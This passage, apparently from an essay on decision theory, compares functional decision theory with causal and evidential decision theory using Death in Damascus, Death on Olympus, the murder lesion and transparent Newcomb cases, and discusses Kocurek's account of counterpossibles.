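Yudkowsky and Soares also use commitments to show that a predictor differs from a mere correlation. Before the prediction, a causalist would willingly bind herself to take one box, but if a lesion caused both smoking and cancer, she would not bind herself to give up smoking. Likewise, before Death wrote his entry, she would willingly bind herself to buy the coin. Once he has written it, she can consistently say that it is too late to bind herself. A follower of FDT sees no need for a binding promise, because Death's prediction depends on her decision procedure whenever she uses it.

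Whether FDT recommends buying the coin therefore depends on how Death makes his predictions. In one version of their paper, Soares and Levinstein say that Death runs a copy, or near copy, of your procedure. In the journal version, he can simply look you up in a reliable appointment book. But a reliable prediction isn't enough to make FDT recommend buying. Soares and Levinstein also describe a predictor in Newcomb's problem who goes only by eye colour, because 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both boxes too, since her procedure has no influence on her eyes. If Death went only by where you were born, a follower of FDT would likewise treat his location as fixed and refuse the coin. Ahmed doesn't say how Death predicts, and Soares and Levinstein admit that FDT needs a more general account of when a prediction depends on your procedure.

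FDT's defenders also have to limit the average-returns argument. In "Murder Lesion", Soares and Levinstein's version of the case of the would-be killer who may have a brain lesion, a fifth of the population has the lesion, a hit is worth 10 and a miss −30. On one way of filling in the details, FDT recommends shooting, because 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Soares and Levinstein accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Causalists explain the deaths of travellers who refuse the coin in the same way. According to FDT, the cases differ because Death's entry depends on your decision procedure and the lesion does not. FDT's case for buying the coin can therefore be no stronger than the idea of subjunctive dependence.

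### Death on Olympus

Soares and Levinstein concede that some version of CDT might recommend the coin, and the smallest-shortfall rule does. Greene suggests redescribing the options instead. If deliberation ends in a tie, perhaps you can't simply choose Aleppo, and can only let a tie-break that Death has foreseen decide where you go or pay for one he hasn't foreseen. The foreseen tie-break is worth 0 and the coin is worth 5 − Δ, so CDT would recommend paying. Joyce would object that going to Aleppo is still one of your options.

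To catch these versions as well, Soares and Levinstein add "Death on Olympus". You can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay to climb Mount Olympus. Death has predicted which of the three you will choose. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth more than the cost of the climb. If you survive there, you miss the conversation, and the climb costs slightly more than your life is worth to you. Dividing their dollar figures by 100 gives:

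| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Climb Olympus | −0.01 | −0.01 | 5 |

If Death predicts perfectly, people who climb get 5 and everyone else gets 0, so EDT and FDT both recommend climbing. But each city is better than Olympus wherever Death is. This gives a causalist a stronger reason to refuse to climb than to refuse the coin, since the coin is better than a city if Death is in that city. Weatherson takes a causal theory to be one that recommends the dominant option when the prediction is causally independent of your choice.

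The versions of CDT that recommend buying the coin differ on whether to climb. On Greene's suggestion, the foreseen tie-break between the cities is still better than climbing, wherever Death is, so a causalist who paid the merchant would still refuse to climb. The smallest-shortfall rule recommends climbing, since a climber falls short of the best alternative by 5 and someone who goes to a city falls short by 10. It therefore agrees with EDT and FDT, but only by recommending a dominated option. The related rule that compares each option with the average of all three ranks them almost equally. With Soares and Levinstein's dollar values, each city falls short of the average by $333 and Olympus by $333.33, so the rule recommends a city. If the conversation with the gods were worth one dollar more, it would recommend climbing.

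Olympus is a problem for more versions of CDT than the coin is, but it is less likely to persuade a causalist. Someone who takes both boxes because doing so is better whatever the predictor has done has the same reason not to climb. Soares and Levinstein say intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle the dispute, but they think the verdict about Olympus is clearer. Some causalists may agree. Spencer and Wells, for example, defend taking both boxes but deny that you must always avoid dominated options.

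### Supposing that a procedure gives a different output

The main technical gap in FDT concerns its "do". A procedure is a mathematical function, so mathematics determines its output for a given input. If your procedure selects the coin, then supposing that it selects Aleppo is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 makes 7000. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*. Soares and Levinstein admit that nobody has a full theory of counterpossibles, or of how similar two procedures must be for their outputs to vary together.

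Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), argues that this matters less than it seems to. Kocurek favours CDT but thinks FDT can usually avoid the impossible supposition, because "your decision procedure" can work like "the winner of the race". Someone else could have won the race, even though the person who won could not have been a different person. Likewise, you could have had a different procedure. Most people don't know exactly which procedure they use, so they can ask what would happen if their procedure, whatever it is, recommended Aleppo, without supposing anything impossible. In that situation a reliable Death would have written Aleppo in his book, so an ordinary traveller can calculate FDT's values for the cities and the coin without a theory of counterpossibles.

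The problem returns for an agent who is certain which procedure it uses and would keep using it whatever it recommended. Kocurek's examples are a philosopher completely convinced of one decision theory and an artificial agent that can read its own source code. For them, FDT does need probabilities on impossible suppositions, and it is unclear whether these would be coherent. If you suppose that a claim is both true and false, the claim and its negation each seem to have a probability of 1, but their probabilities should add up to 1.

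Kocurek attributes this worry to Wolfgang Schwarz, who published his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper in *On Functional Decision Theory* and explained why he thinks their theory is wrong. Kocurek answers the worry by separating the agent's use of words like "not" from the theorist's. The agent's words can change meaning under an impossible supposition, while the theorist's keep their ordinary meaning and the probabilities still add up. To judge a counterpossible, you find reinterpretations of the agent's terms that make the supposition true, and check what else they make true. Which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context, and Kocurek leaves open how to choose them.

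Even with a complete theory of counterpossibles, many people would find FDT's recommendations hard to accept. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and you see $1,000,000 in one and $1,000 in the other. Under CDT and EDT, you should take both. Under FDT, you should leave the $1,000 behind, because if your decision procedure recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have left the $1,000,000 box empty. Kocurek considers this a serious problem for FDT. Greene considers it a strength, since in a world full of transparent boxes, people who follow CDT or EDT would usually find the $1,000,000 missing.
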